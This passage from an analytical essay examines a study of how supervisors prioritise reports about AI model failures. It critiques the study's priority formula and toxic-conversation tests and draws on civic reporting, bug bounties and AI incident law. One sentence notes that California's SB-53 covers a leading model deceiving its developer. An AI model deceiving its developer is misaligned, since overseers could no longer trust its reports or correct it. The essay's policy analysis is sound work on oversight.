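The formula for the priority policy also doesn't seem to match its results. It has the supervisor choose the set of reports with the highest total priority that fits within its review budget, which should favour reports with a low review cost. A typical expert report has a priority of 4.4 and a review cost of about 20 units, while four typical community reports have a combined priority of 12 and a combined review cost of about 18. A supervisor following the formula would take the four community reports. Its mean review cost should then be lower than the 8.60 under order of arrival, and experts should receive less attention.

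The reported mean cost instead rises to 11.18. A likely explanation is that the program sorted reports by priority and worked down the list until capacity ran out. The text describes the policy similarly, as taking the most significant risks first. The two rules have opposite implications for experts, so anyone building on the results should check which one is in the code that Cebrian and colleagues published.

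The logarithm in the priority score matters for the same reason. Cebrian and colleagues use it to stop extreme cases from dominating, but it makes no difference to a supervisor that starts at the top of a list, because it doesn't change the order of the reports. It matters only when the supervisor adds scores together.

### The test on real conversations

Cebrian and colleagues then applied their method to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used the 152,296 conversations marked as toxic and treated each one as a report. Software had scored them for insults, threats and similar content. The researchers calculated each conversation's review cost from the sum of its scores and its potential damage from the highest score. They used the number of turns as the measure of accessibility.

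The priority policy dealt with the most toxic conversations early and the milder ones later. This shows that the sorting works on real text, as expected. Cost and damage are both calculated from the same toxicity scores, so harmful conversations will necessarily score high on cost. The measure of accessibility is also doubtful, since a problem that appears only after ten exchanges is arguably harder to encounter than one that appears at once.

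WildChat can't be used to test the feedback. Nobody sent these conversations to a supervisor, and the data don't separate experts, crowd testers and ordinary users or show whether anyone gave up after being ignored. The simulated supervisor also worked until it had cleared the backlog, so it delayed the milder conversations but never abandoned them.

Another test used ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 annotated reports from an online chatbot demonstration. The mean priority of processed reports was 0.63 with prioritisation and 0.57 without. Choosing reports by priority nearly always raises their average priority, so this result adds little evidence.

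### Whether ignored reporters give up

The best evidence that people report more when their reports are acted on comes from FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken streetlights and graffiti to the local council. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people made between 2007 and 2013. People whose first problem was fixed were 57% more likely to report a second one than people whose first problem was not. At least half of all users never sent a second report.

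Sjoberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which people take part if *P* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *P* is the chance that their report has an effect, *B* is the benefit to them and *C* is the time and effort of reporting. If a pothole they reported is repaired, their estimate of *P* rises.

The study is observational, so councils' responsiveness may not fully explain why some users reported again. Users as well as councils could mark a problem as fixed, and keen users may have been more likely both to do so and to report again. People can also see that a pothole has gone, but someone who reports a chatbot's bad advice on tenancy law may never learn that the developer corrected it. A supervisor that acts on users' reports could therefore still discourage them if it doesn't tell them what happened.

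The effect is probably weaker for professionals. A specialist a developer pays by the hour will keep reporting as long as the contract lasts. Independent evaluators also kept publishing findings between 2023 and 2026, although the Belfer Center study found that companies rarely responded adequately in public. Cebrian and colleagues use the same equation for all three sources, so they may overstate how much attention encourages experts and understate how easily unpaid users give up.

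### Lessons from software bug bounties

Companies have run bug bounty programmes for much longer than they have collected reports about AI models. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked bug hunters what mattered to them. Rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits, and programmes differed mainly in scope, meaning which systems and bugs a company accepts reports about. This supports the idea that the rules for receiving reports influence where people look, but it doesn't show that outsiders stop looking when a company favours experts.

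The scope of reward programmes already affects AI reports. Longpre and colleagues note that Google's programme accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes, and sends complaints about harmful content to separate channels. A tester who wants a reward therefore has less reason to look for harmful content, however serious it is. Unlike the reporters in the simulation, the tester can know what the programme accepts before sending anything.

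*Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) describes how bug hunters switch to newly launched programmes, leaving older ones with fewer reports. It also argues that paying only the first person to report a bug discourages careful write-ups, because a hunter who takes an extra day to document a problem may lose the reward to someone faster. The paper is a proposal for a new kind of programme, so it is weaker evidence than data on what hunters did.

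The simulation has no invalid reports, whereas most reports to Google's bug bounty programmes don't lead Google to a bug in any product, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). The simulated supervisor also knows every report's damage and accessibility before reviewing it. A real supervisor would have to read each report to score it, which would use up some of the capacity that prioritising is supposed to save.

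Asking reporters to rate their own findings would give them a reason to exaggerate. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve* (2024), a maintainer of open-source software describes bounty hunters who would "check off all the maximums" in the hope of a higher payment. In the simulation, claiming ten times the true damage would raise a typical community report's score from 3.0 to about 5.3, well above the typical expert report's score. A priority system based on self-assessment could therefore favour the reporters who exaggerate most over honest reporters from any group.

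### What incident rules already leave out

Laws on AI incidents also prioritise the most serious cases. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so near misses don't count. Sidhu and colleagues report that companies have two days to notify the authorities of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. California's SB-53 goes slightly further and covers some cases in which a leading model deceives its developer and so increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

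The difference continues after a report arrives. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act explicitly requires authorities to act on a serious incident only when it involves a high-risk AI system. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it leaves comparable action to the European Commission's discretion.

A threshold is sensible when staff are few, but minor reports may contain early signs of a major problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that less severe incidents may precede every serious one. For example, a chatbot might repeatedly recommend slightly wrong doses of a mild painkiller before recommending a fatal dose of a stronger one. Sidhu and colleagues add that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

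Automatic monitoring can't replace people's reports yet. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, ones that automated monitors had missed or did not report first. The incidents were service failures, and the people may have included engineers as well as customers, so the percentage may be different for harmful answers. It still suggests that a developer could lose a lot of information if people stopped reporting.

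None of these sources shows that favouring expert reports has narrowed what people find in AI models. Cebrian and colleagues describe a plausible way this could happen, and FixMyStreet provides decent evidence for one part of it, that people are more likely to report again when their reports get results. Nobody knows how large the effect would be for AI.

### Reserving some of the capacity

Even so, a supervisor can guard against the risk with fairly little effort, for example by reserving part of its capacity for each source. At the simulation's average effort for each type of report, a fifth of the capacity would cover about seven community reports a month, or one or two expert reports.

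A larger reserve would be harder to justify. If the supervisor gave each source a third of its capacity, it could review 12 of the 25 community reports, seven of the 12 crowd reports and only two of the five expert reports. It might then leave a credible warning about a biological weapon unread while it dealt with complaints about tone. The supervisor should be able to exceed any quota to review urgent reports, whoever sends them.

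The supervisor could choose the reserved reports at random. Seven random community reports a month would make a sample of 84 a year. That sample would have about a 99% chance of including a fault that appears in 5% of community reports, but only about an 8% chance of including one that appears in 1 in 1,000. Random sampling is therefore useful for noticing common problems with low scores, but the supervisor still needs priorities to find rare catastrophes.

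A random sample can also reveal errors in the scoring. If several low-scoring reports turn out to be serious, the supervisor has been underrating such reports. A supervisor that reads only high-scoring reports can't detect this error, because it never sees the reports it wrongly dismissed.

In the simulation, reviewing a variety of risk types addressed only about 5% less damage per unit of effort than strict priority. But this policy doesn't guarantee that the reports come from a variety of people, since a supervisor could fill its bias category with expert reports and still ignore what users say about bias. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that this policy can overlook community reports too.

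Another approach is to count minor reports before investigating them individually. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes labelling each class of incidents by the phase it has reached, and overseeing it more closely once it crosses a set threshold. Forty similar complaints about wrong benefit advice could then trigger one investigation, although none would have scored highly alone. The supervisor would have to guard against organised campaigns, since one group could send all forty.

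*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and warns that agencies need enough staff to review them. If an agency invites reports it has no time to read, people may come to think that reporting is pointless.

A developer or supervisor could run an experiment to measure how much its response affects later reporting. It would investigate reports as usual, but randomly choose which reporters receive a specific account of what it did and which receive only an automatic acknowledgement. After six months, it would compare how many people in each group had reported again, and whether their later reports were valid and covered different problems. It would need to analyse experts, crowd testers and ordinary users separately, because the case for protecting community reports depends on whether ordinary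 users are the ones who stop reporting.
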